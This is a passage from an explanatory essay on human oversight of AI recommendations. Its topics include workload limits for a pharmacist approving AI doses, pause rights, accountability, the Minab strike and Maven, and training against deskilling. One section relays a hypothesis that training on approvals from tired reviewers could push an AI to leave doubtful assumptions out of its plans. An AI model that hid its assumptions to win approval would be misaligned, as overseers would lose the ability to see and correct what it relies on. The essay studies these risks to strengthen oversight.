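Those checklists listed actions, such as giving a particular drug, rather than prompts for people to examine their own thinking. Checklists of biases have done worse. In a randomised trial in 2019, Eoin O'Sullivan and Susie Schofield tested SLOW, a short reminder to pause and question a diagnosis, and found no significant reduction in errors. A supervisor's checklist should therefore contain actions. An instruction such as "Phone the ward about infection" is more likely to help than a warning such as "Beware of automation bias".

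#### An outside reader

People see bias better in others than in themselves, so the obvious remedy is to ask somebody else. Staw and colleagues found some evidence for this when they followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. Banks whose senior managers had recently changed were more likely to write off bad loans. The new managers had not made those loans, so they had less to defend. But a bank in trouble may also replace its managers and clean up its accounts for other reasons, so this finding is suggestive at best.

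Outside readers are themselves prone to hindsight bias. In 2017, Laura Zwaan and colleagues asked 37 doctors to find cognitive biases in written cases. The doctors found about twice as many when the ending implied that the diagnosis had been wrong, and they could not agree on which biases were present. To be useful, an outside reader therefore has to judge the decision before anyone knows the result. She should also see the facts before the tool's recommendation, or the recommendation will anchor her too.

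During a surge, the nearest colleague is probably under the same stress and looking at the same board. Someone at another site would be a better choice if they can answer within a minute or two. Researchers have not tested that arrangement under stress.

#### Making the agent argue both sides

Software could do part of the reader's job. The paper on the Anthropic trial suggests that agents should make the best case for each option or ask for the person's view first. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) suggests giving an agent standing instructions to point out each judgement call and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Before putting his name to an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain how its conclusions would change under the alternatives.

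Nobody in the trial tested these ideas. They seem promising because in 39% of the decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, so the analysts may not have noticed that there was anything to decide. But an agent that writes both arguments can still make one of them better.

### Practised judgement instead of lists

Some people think this attention to biases is misplaced. A supervisor with three minutes to decide cannot check herself for a hundred or more named errors. Many of these errors are also opposites, so trying to avoid one can lead to another. If she worries about action bias, for example, she may wait too long. Stress also reduces the working memory that such self-examination needs.

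On this view, the supervisor has to rely on practised judgement, which lets her see what matters in a case without going through rules. Aristotle called this *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, and held that it comes from experience and depends on good character. Barry Schwartz and Kenneth Sharpe defend it in *Practical Wisdom* (2010), arguing that rules and incentives can weaken the judgement professionals need. Character matters because the hardest part of an override may be accepting blame for a delay or telling a senior manager that she does not know, and learning about biases such as anchoring will not give her the courage to refuse if she lacks it.

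Medical research gives this view some support. Geoffrey Norman and colleagues argued in 2017 that many diagnostic errors come from gaps in knowledge. They also argued that teaching doctors about biases has mostly failed to reduce errors, and that helping them use what they know about diseases works somewhat better. Daniel Kahneman, who helped establish the study of biases, wrote that decades of research had barely improved his own intuitive judgements.

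Kahneman and Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to learn from and the person has had enough practice with good feedback. In one study, listing prices influenced estate agents' valuations despite their years of practice. A firefighter often learns within minutes whether a judgement was right, but a supervisor approving an AI system's recommendations often lacks that feedback, and the system may change with the next update.

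People usually judge their own character by their intentions, just as they judge their own bias, so relying on character has a similar weakness. Even if all the analysts in Anthropic's trial were honest and conscientious, most would still have passed on the agent's arguments as their own reasons.

The critics are right that a list of biases is of little use to a supervisor with three minutes to decide. The methods with the best evidence do not depend on such a list. They are setting a limit for when to stop, writing down a first answer and calling someone outside. A supervisor can use them before or around the decision, and can practise them until they are habits. She also needs the character the critics describe, because a limit does not help someone who is afraid to act on it.

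How far the bed manager can trust her own judgement depends on the kind of decision. She has made thousands of transfers and learns within the hour whether most of them have worked, so her sense that a bed is wrong for a patient deserves weight even before she can explain it. City-wide surges are too rare for her to have learned as much from them, so she has much less reason to trust her judgement about diverting ambulances, even when she feels sure.

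## Setting workload, time and authority in the organisation

A supervisor needs time to form her own account, check a recommendation and keep a log, and somebody else usually decides how much time she has. In an invented example, a hospital pharmacist has final authority over drug doses that an AI system recommends. The system sends her 600 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, and no dose reaches a patient until she approves it:

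28,800 seconds ÷ 600 = 48 seconds each

A proper check takes six minutes, because she has to read the notes, find the latest blood results and sometimes phone the ward:

480 minutes ÷ 6 = 80 checks

She can check 13% of the doses if she takes no breaks and spends no time approving the other 520. Better judgement would not raise that share. Before the shift starts, her manager has the figures to work out that she will approve most doses on trust.

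### Five ways to change the numbers

| Choice | Effect in the example | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer approvals | The system sets 400 routine doses itself, leaving 200 | She spends her time on harder cases | Nobody sees a routine error before it reaches a patient |
| Sorting by risk | She checks the 80 riskiest doses | It needs no extra staff | It is only as good as the sorting |
| More staff | Eight pharmacists can check all 600 | Every dose gets a proper check | Pharmacists are expensive and scarce |
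| Slower operation | The hospital handles 80 doses a shift | Every dose gets a proper check | 520 doses wait |
| Automatic limits | Software blocks any dose above a set maximum | Limits still work when people are tired | They miss wrong doses below the maximum and block some right ones above it |

The choices work better together. If the system sets 400 routine doses within automatic limits, the other 200 need 20 hours of checking, which three pharmacists can do in a shift. The hospital can review a sample of the 400 afterwards.

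Slowing down suits organisations that control their own workload. A military staff that chooses the date of an attack can finish reviewing its targets first, but a hospital can't control when patients fall ill.

Grouping related decisions can also reduce the number of approvals. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest letting an AI agent finish a logical unit of work before showing the person all the changes together. The pharmacist could review one patient's nine drugs at once and more easily spot any that interact. The drawback is that one careless approval would let through nine doses.

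### When the AI does the sorting

Sorting is the cheapest choice, and the AI's own confidence is the easiest thing to sort by. Suppose 30 of the 600 doses are wrong. In 15 cases, the patient is unusual and the system's confidence is low. In the other 15, the record is out of date, perhaps because nobody has entered the patient's new weight, but the system's confidence is high because all its data agree.

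The system sends the pharmacist its 80 least certain doses, which include 12 of the errors about unusual patients but none of the 15 errors from old records. If she detects 60% of the errors in the doses she checks, she catches about seven. However good she is, she will not catch the errors from old records, because she never checks those doses.

The EDPS paper warns against assuming that automated systems will hand over unusual cases, because they often cannot assess the limits of their own abilities. Its examples include Babylon Health's symptom checker, which Britain's health regulator criticised in 2018 after the tool failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks.

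A random sample can reveal the problem. Suppose the pharmacist checks the 60 least certain doses, which contain ten errors, and a random 20 of the other 540. The system rated those 540 doses safe, but they contain 20 errors. Adding the sample lowers her average catch from 7.2 errors a shift to 6.4. But over 30 shifts she checks 600 random doses and catches about 13 errors in them. Dividing by her detection rate gives an estimate of about 22 errors, or 3.7% of the sample.

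The hospital can read those 13 cases and find that most involve old records. It can then sort doses by the age of the record, which does not depend on the AI's confidence. It can also sort by how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could reverse it.

### Information from outside the system

To catch an outdated patient weight, the pharmacist needs a source outside the system, as the bed manager was for the nurse who phoned. A colleague who visits the wards could be that source, but cutting ward visits is easy to justify because on most days they only confirm what is in the record.

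Organisations also lose warnings that somebody has already written down. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, calls this "qualification attrition". Assumptions, doubts and objections drop out as analysts, AI systems and managers each summarise the work of the one before. Even if everyone does their part competently, the person who authorises the decision may not learn what it depends on. For example, a weight recorded as "82 kg, patient's own estimate, March" can easily become "82 kg" by the time it reaches the pharmacist.

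Hill's paper is theoretical and does not measure how often this happens. The hospital could still try a remedy, since it would take little effort to require every summary to keep the date and source of any fact that would change the decision.

### The right to pause

A supervisor who suspects a fault in the system itself needs to be able to stop the system before she can prove the fault. At 600 doses in eight hours, a five-minute pause delays about six doses. That delay is worth accepting if she has just seen two patient records with the same impossible weight.

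Martin Landau and Donald Chisholm described a much more expensive pause on the US aircraft carrier Carl Vinson. A seaman reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could suck it in. The crew diverted aircraft already in the air to bases on land until they found the tool. The next day, officers commended the seaman at a ceremony on deck. If they had punished him for losing the tool, the next sailor to lose one might have kept quiet.

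Supervisors have a real right to pause an AI system only if they can do so without a manager's prior approval. Staff need to know in advance who can use this right, what happens to waiting cases, and who restarts the system and how soon. The organisation should also promise that a pause made in good faith won't harm anyone's appraisal, even if it turns out to have been unnecessary.

### Rewarding and punishing overrides

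If the hospital investigates every override that delays a treatment but never investigates approvals that go wrong, the safest course for the pharmacist's career is to approve everything. The EDPS paper makes a similar point, that supervisors can use their authority only if they do not fear consequences for doing so.

People also adopt their employer's priorities without being threatened. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments on how 1,400 professionals used AI advice about hiring and lending. According to the EDPS, participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests.

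Making people answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions can reduce automation bias. In a study published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to justify their performance or accuracy missed fewer problems and followed wrong advice less often. Making students answer for other parts of the task, such as speed, did not have this benefit. A hospital that judges its pharmacist by doses per hour is therefore unlikely to reduce her automation bias.

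The effect of accountability may not carry over to experienced staff. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 professional pilots in 1998, telling them they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt responsible for their performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Putting a name on an approval form may therefore achieve little by itself.

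Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research on accountability in 1999. They concluded that it encourages careful thought when people know, before they form an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience that cares how they decide and whose views they don't know. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it.

For the hospital, this suggests that a senior pharmacist should review a random selection of approvals and overrides, checking what the supervisor looked at as well as how the patient did. A target for the number of overrides would be a mistake, since the supervisor could meet it by rejecting good doses. A low number is little evidence of whether she is supervising well or badly. The EDPS paper cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in which police followed the recommendation in 95% of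 cases, but as in Durham, the system may usually have been right.

### Dissent and the second opinion

In December 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was dealing with a landing-gear problem. Ten people died. The other crew members knew fuel was running low but did not get the captain to see how urgent it was. Airlines responded to this and similar accidents with crew resource management, which trains junior crew to speak up and captains to listen.

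Rank seems to matter. US investigators reviewed 37 airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part, and found that the captain had been flying in about four-fifths of them. Captains and first officers usually take turns flying, so one would expect about half. First officers may have found it harder to challenge a captain's mistake than captains did to correct theirs, though captains may also have taken the more difficult flights.

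Evidence that the training prevents accidents is limited. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies in 2001 and found that it generally improved attitudes and behaviour, but they could not establish an effect on safety. Airline accidents are so rare that an effect would be hard to detect. There is more data from surgery. In 2010 Julia Neily and colleagues reported that surgical deaths fell by 18% in a year at 74 US veterans' hospitals with team training based on these methods, and by 7% at 34 that had not yet received the training. The hospitals were not assigned at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap.

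Crew resource management makes dissent a routine duty. Many hospitals teach a "two-challenge rule", under which a person who gets no proper answer to a concern raises it again and then goes to someone with the power to act. The rule should cover everyone who might have relevant information, including a technician who notices that a ward's scales are broken.

Adding a second approver may help less than managers expect. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared people working alone with two-person crews whose members shared the same automated aid. The crews were just as likely to follow the aid's wrong advice or miss what it did not flag.

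The EDPS paper recommends a second reviewer for critical decisions, either to review the first person's decision or to judge the case separately, with neither person knowing what the other thinks. Separate judgements avoid anchoring, but if each person takes six minutes per dose, two pharmacists can still check only 80 doses a shift between them. The hospital should reserve separate judgements for the few drugs that could kill a patient within minutes.

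### Handing over between shifts

In 1988 the night shift on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. A public inquiry concluded that this probably caused the gas leak that led to the explosion. The disaster killed 167 people.

A structured handover can prevent everyday mistakes. Amy Starmer and colleagues introduced one for doctors on children's wards at nine hospitals and reported in 2014 that errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. The doctor handing over explains how ill each patient is, what still needs doing and what might go wrong, and the doctor taking over repeats the main points back. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed.

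Someone supervising an AI system has more to pass on at the end of a shift. A pharmacist taking over, for example, needs to know which recommendations her colleague refused and why, what the system has been getting wrong that day, and which decisions have yet to take effect. Otherwise the system may recommend a refused dose again soon after the shift changes, and the new pharmacist may approve it.

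If managers do not count a 15-minute handover as work, staff will cut it short whenever the ward is busy. A busy shift takes longer to hand over, so the hospital should overlap shifts and reduce the 600-dose workload to make time for it.

### High-reliability organisations

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe drew many of these practices together in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). They wanted to explain how some organisations, including aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants, do dangerous work with few serious accidents. They describe people who treat small failures as warnings, distrust simple explanations, keep track of what front-line staff are doing and prepare to recover from mistakes. In a crisis, these organisations let the person who knows most about the problem decide, whatever their rank.

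The main criticism of this account is that it generalises from selected cases. Researchers chose the original organisations for their good safety records and then looked for common habits. To find out whether those habits prevent accidents, they would also have to look for them in organisations that failed. The US Navy ran both the admired carriers and the Vincennes, whose crew shot down an airliner.

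Safety records can also mislead. The US military had never had an accidental nuclear detonation when Scott Sagan examined its control of nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), but he found a series of dangerous close calls, which people had good reasons not to report.

An aircraft carrier has thousands of crew members who train constantly, and few hospitals could afford that much spare capacity. Weick and Sutcliffe's principles work better as questions for a manager than as a proven method. For example, a manager could usefully ask what the pharmacist should do when she notices a small failure and has 48 seconds until the next dose.

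### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. The school was one of more than 1,000 targets hit within 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and identifies possible targets.

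#### What is established

The US military used outdated information. According to Defense One (2026), the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the school building had once belonged to the neighbouring military base, and that a fence was put up between them at some point between 2013 and 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building as part of the base. According to Just Security, officers reportedly drew up the coordinates from that label without checking it against current images.

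Some analysts had noticed the changes, but their observations never reached the main targeting database, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026).

Unnamed sources also told CNN that commanders had ignored warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays that the targeting platform carried alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, reports that senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets. The Pentagon has not confirmed this. If the account is right, the software successfully sorted out the old records for checking, but the people who set the pace overrode it.

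The military has since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which also relays Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building is civilian. The military also reviews planned targets more thoroughly before a strike.

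#### What is disputed

Accounts conflict on what part AI played in the strike. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that human error was more probable (reproduced in Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*). By September, officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry were listing heavy reliance on AI among the causes. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. The Pentagon says that Maven does not select targets by itself and that commanders decide. By late November, the Pentagon had still not published its findings.

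These accounts can all be partly true. Maven could have recommended the building because of the old label, and a person could have approved it for the same reason, in which case the approval would have added no independent check.

The US military has made this kind of mistake without AI. In May 1999 a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but misidentified the building, and the databases that should have revealed the mistake did not have the embassy's current address. An intelligence officer raised doubts beforehand, but the strike went ahead.

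AI probably mattered most because of its speed. Defense One argues that Maven lets the targeting process move faster than people can validate its steps. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI that copies existing procedures can speed up such errors.

#### Whether there was time to check

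The military had prepared many of its 1,000 targets before the war, so dividing 24 hours by 1,000 to get 86 seconds per target is a misleading measure of the time available to check them. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* says that the military had reportedly added hundreds of locations to its lists in the preceding weeks. If checking a recent satellite image takes an hour, checking 1,000 targets takes 1,000 hours, or a week's work for 25 analysts. The hour is a guess, and a full review would take longer. But a military that could choose when to attack seems to have had time for a check of this size. Even if a brief chance to strike Iran's leaders fixed the date, the military could have struck buildings later.

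So the strike is better evidence about priorities than about the limits of human attention. According to Erfan (2026), in the partisan newsletter *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, Bloomberg's list of causes also includes staffing cuts.

New alerts alone may not prevent a repeat, because commanders reportedly bypassed the old ones. A stronger design would block any target with an expired record until a named person had looked at a recent image and entered the image's date. Software could also compare each target with public maps, an idea that The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes to targeting experts.

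#### Learning from the strike

As of early July, military leaders had not ordered the usual full intelligence review of the strike, according to Cohen. Central Command had also restricted access to interviews with the people involved, although commanders still launching strikes could have learned from those interviews. An official told CNN that the Pentagon's independent investigation replaced the usual review and needed more time because the failures went back years.

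An independent investigation may well be better at assigning fault, but it is slower. By the end of the war's first month, 13,000 targets had been struck. Hudson (2026) points out in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly after grave civilian harm. The pharmacist's right to pause depends on her own suspicion, whereas a rule like the one Hudson wants would stop the work automatically, so nobody would have to risk a career by asking for a pause.

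### The case against relying on human approval

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably provide the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies may do harm by giving a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt a poor algorithm and harder to hold vendors and policymakers to account. On this view, a hospital that would never let an unreliable system set doses alone might still buy one because a pharmacist will approve each dose.

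In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how the nearest human operator may absorb the blame when an automated system fails, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Memex's *Moral crumple zones* includes the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the safety driver of an Uber test car among its examples.

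An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its safety driver had been watching a television programme on her phone, so she was partly responsible. But Uber had earlier cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and investigators found that it had not done enough to make sure drivers paid attention. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company.

Blame can also shift from people to the AI. If the Pentagon concluded that AI had caused the Minab strike, commanders who bypassed the warnings might escape scrutiny. The EDPS paper recommends asking why the arrangement allowed an error before asking why a particular person failed to stop it. Both questions are fair here, since those commanders reportedly had the information and the authority to act on it.

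#### How AI agents make oversight harder

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current AI agents wear down the people who oversee them. An agent keeps asking its user for permission, and the user, who has her own work to finish, gradually stops reading what she approves. She loses track of what the agent is doing, and her skills fade, as Bainbridge warned.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train AI systems partly on people's approval. If tired reviewers approve 70% of plans that list their doubtful assumptions and 90% of plans that leave them out, training on those approvals would favour plans without the assumptions, even if nobody intended it. Reviewers find those plans even easier to approve.

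The argument about approval fatigue is convincing, and the 48-second calculation supports it. The evidence for lasting mental decline is weaker because it relies partly on users' own reports and an early study of brain activity during essay writing. The feedback loop is a hypothesis connecting findings from separate studies, and Mitchell and colleagues describe it as potential.

### Repairing oversight or restricting use

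Mitchell and colleagues suggest that employers repair oversight by requiring breaks, rotating staff between tasks, sharing long-running work among several people and no longer rewarding the volume of output. They also suggest that the person who approves an AI's work should not benefit from its approval. They point out that breaks, rotation and audits keep working even when a supervisor's judgement is failing, because they don't depend on her noticing the problem. Software could also detect reviews that get faster while approvals stay constant. But they warn that managers could use such monitoring to assess staff, who might then wait a minute before each approval without reading the work.

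They answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine leaves the user to evaluate results, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. Another is that better explanations will solve the problem. They agree that explanations help, but reply that tired people do not read them closely. A third is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training AI on careless approvals could make it worse.

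In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former Ranger platoon leader describes authorising fire on the wrong location in Afghanistan in 2009, when every report he had pointed the same way. Two Rangers were wounded. He still opposes handing lethal decisions in close combat to machines, but he thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have helped. AI used this way gives people reasons to stop as well as targets to approve.

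Better working conditions have a limited effect if an organisation buys AI to work faster. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts a report by the Israeli magazine +972 that soldiers in Gaza acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected Hamas members, although it was wrong in as many as 10% of cases. The magazine's sources said they spent about 20 seconds on each target. The Israeli military disputed this account and said that analysts examine targets independently. If the sources are right, breaks and rotation would have made little difference, because nobody can verify a person's identity and role in 20 seconds.

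Green argues that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it. The public would then review the plan before the system goes into service. The EDPS paper similarly says that human oversight cannot make up for a system that is scientifically unreliable or violates basic rights. It would reject some uses outright, such as software that claims to read job applicants' emotions.

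The strongest objection to restricting AI is that people also make fatal mistakes without it, as Belgrade and the Vincennes show. If a hospital refused a system that makes fewer errors than the staff it replaces, more patients would die. But an organisation has to show that its system makes fewer errors. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia.

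Both positions lead to the same test. The EDPS paper says an organisation should treat a system as if it were acting on its own when people rely heavily on its recommendations. The hospital should therefore ask whether it would let the AI set 520 doses a shift with no pharmacist involved. If the AI's measured error rates justify that, the hospital can say so openly, take the pharmacist's name off those doses and give her six minutes for each of the remaining 80. If they don't, the hospital needs more pharmacists or fewer doses before it switches the system on.

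## Training supervisors and testing whether they can do the task

A pharmacist with six minutes for each dose has time to catch an error, but the hospital still has to teach her how and test whether she can. The training described here has four stages. There is evidence for most of the stages separately, but nobody has tested the whole sequence on people who supervise AI.

### The order of training

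The pharmacist first learns to set doses without AI, so that she has an answer of her own to compare with the system's. People can finish a task with AI and learn little from doing it. In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software developers, most of them junior, use a programming library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, and those without one averaged 67%.

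Next she learns how this system fails. She works through its real mistakes, sorted by cause, such as an out-of-date weight in the patient's record. For each case, she says what she would have done and then sees the answer. The cases should also include correct recommendations that looked strange, or she will only learn to reject more. She needs a new set of cases whenever an update changes the kinds of mistakes the system makes.

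In the third stage, the supervisor practises the procedures in calm conditions: giving her own answer first, tracing a fact to its source, keeping the log and pausing the system. She should press the real pause button, on a test copy of the system, and phone the people she would phone in a real incident.

She practises the same procedures under rising stress only after that. She might start with ten doses an hour, then do 15 with the phone ringing, then 15 with a colleague absent and a consultant demanding an answer. She moves up when she meets the standard at her current level.

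The last two stages follow a method from military training. *Stress Exposure Training*, by Driskell and Johnston, describes three phases: trainees learn how stress affects people, acquire the skills they will need, and then use those skills in increasingly realistic conditions. They learn the skills before facing stress because the training seems to work only if they succeed at the task during it. Calm practice alone may not be enough. In a 1984 experiment that Driskell and Johnston cite, ordinary training did not help people who then had to perform under stress.

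### Evidence for practising under stress

The method grew out of stress inoculation training, a treatment for phobias from the 1970s. *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (Saunders, Driskell and colleagues, 1996) pooled 37 studies with 1,837 participants. Training had a correlation of 0.51 with lower anxiety about the task and 0.30 with better performance. If the trained and untrained groups were the same size, a correlation of 0.30 means the average trained person did better than about 73% of untrained people.

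Training correlated more strongly with performance when people acted out the situation (0.48) than when they only imagined it (0.16). Smaller groups also did better. The formula that Saunders and colleagues fitted gives a correlation of about 0.47 for a group of four, 0.31 for eight and 0.14 for twelve. Extra sessions reduced anxiety further but did not improve performance.

These figures are a rough guide at best. Only 11 comparisons measured performance, and only one of those took place outside a laboratory. Many of the studies dealt with fear of situations such as public speaking or exams, which are very different from work in a control room.

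Later trials suggest that people need to practise the task itself under stress. McClernon, McCauley and colleagues, in *Stress training improves performance during a stressful flight*, randomly assigned 30 people who had never flown to learn in a simulator with or without stress training. The group with stress training then flew better in a real aircraft. In *Effects of Brief Mental Skills Training on Emergency Medicine Residents’ Stress Response*, by contrast, 25 doctors learned a breathing and focusing routine a month before a simulated resuscitation. Their anxiety and heart-rate variability did not differ significantly from those of 36 doctors without the training. Bosshard and Gomez (2024), in *Effectiveness of stress arousal reappraisal and stress-is-enhancing mindset interventions on task performance*, estimated that teaching people to regard stress as useful has a small benefit, of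 0.23 of a standard deviation.

#### Whether the gains transfer and last

Some gains from stress training carry over to new conditions. Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001), in *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?*, trained people for one task and one source of stress. The benefit remained when the task or the source of stress changed. This was a laboratory experiment, so the new tasks probably resembled the old ones more than a cyberattack resembles a flu surge.

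Training a general mental ability transfers less well. In *Can cognitive training capitalise on near transfer effects?*, people practised holding back automatic responses. They improved on a similar laboratory test but not on a task where they had to decide whether to shoot. The pharmacist should therefore practise on doses and patient records rather than on games marketed as improving attention.

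There is less evidence on how long the gains last. Arne Nieuwenhuys and Raôul Oudejans reported in 2011 that police officers who had practised against an opponent who fired back still shot more accurately under pressure four months later than officers who had practised on cardboard targets. But Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled 53 articles in 1998 and found that performance fell by more than a standard deviation after a year without practice, and that the drop was larger for mental tasks than for physical ones. Nobody knows the right interval for refresher training in AI supervision. A hospital could repeat the drill after three months and shorten the interval if scores have dropped.

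### The US Navy's programme

After the Vincennes shootdown, the Navy ran a long research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which covered both training and display design. Johnston, Paris and Smith's *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* sets out plans to combine the two in the programme's last phase.

*Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) describes a critical thinking course built on the story, test, evaluate and plan routine, and reports experiments with it. Trained officers noticed more evidence that conflicted with an assessment than untrained officers did, and thought of more ways to explain that evidence.

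The same researchers tried a version of this course on army officers. In *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, Cohen, Freeman and colleagues report that it neither lowered the officers' confidence in their evaluations, which could have made them hesitate, nor made them oversensitive to new information.

The programme also trained teams. Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty reported in 1999 that five-person naval teams did better in simulations after learning to recognise signs of stress and to send one another information before being asked. On the Vincennes, a team trained this way might have sent the captain the aircraft's altitude together with its track number.

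All of these results come from exercises. Mistaken shootdowns are too rare to show whether the training prevents them, and noticing more conflicting evidence is only a step towards a better decision. The officers also interpreted sensor data without a machine recommending an answer. The routine is still sensible to teach supervisors, but its effect on their detection rate is unknown.

### Whether people lose skill by working with AI

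Lenharo (2026) reports a US survey in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI (*Is AI ruining our skills?*). The best-known evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

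Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths in late 2021. The AI was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

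On days with AI the rate was 25.3%. The doctors had found adenomas more often before AI was introduced, but a comparison limited to the later period would suggest that AI raised detection by about three points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this effect may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in some earlier trials.

#### Other explanations for the fall

The design cannot prove that AI caused the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, the centres took patients from their waiting lists instead, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors may have found less, and nobody recorded how long they spent looking. The mix of patients changed too, although adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall.

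Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have kept their skill but stopped trying as hard, since three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over an average of 27 years. In that case they would need a reason to concentrate, whereas lost skill would call for practice.

#### The Norwegian trial

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

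| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing access to the AI. The less experienced doctors did better while they had it, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they kept none of the gain.

This is reassuring, but it doesn't overturn the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The lower limit corresponds to a fall in the detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the doctors in their own study had stopped. The effect may be real but temporary. A supervisor who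 uses AI every day and has to manage without it during a breakdown is in the same position as the Polish doctors.

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that detection without AI held steady over three years. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal", though doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. Sánchez considers the Polish finding a signal to investigate rather than an established effect.

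In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. Their hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with the skills a supervisor needs when an AI system fails: keeping track of where they were without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments.

#### Regular work without AI

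Working without AI some of the time may not be enough to maintain people's skills. The Polish doctors did 47% of their later examinations without it, yet their adenoma rate on those examinations fell. If AI caused the fall, that much unassisted work did not prevent it. The doctors probably needed feedback as well, such as a monthly figure for their own adenoma rate without AI.

If the AI improves care, switching it off also makes care worse. The pharmacist can mostly avoid this by setting one dose in ten herself before she sees the AI's recommendation, so the patient still benefits from both her judgement and the recommendation. If this doubles the time for those doses to 12 minutes, she can handle about 73 doses a shift instead of 80. But she gets practice, and the hospital gets a continuous record of her accuracy without the system.

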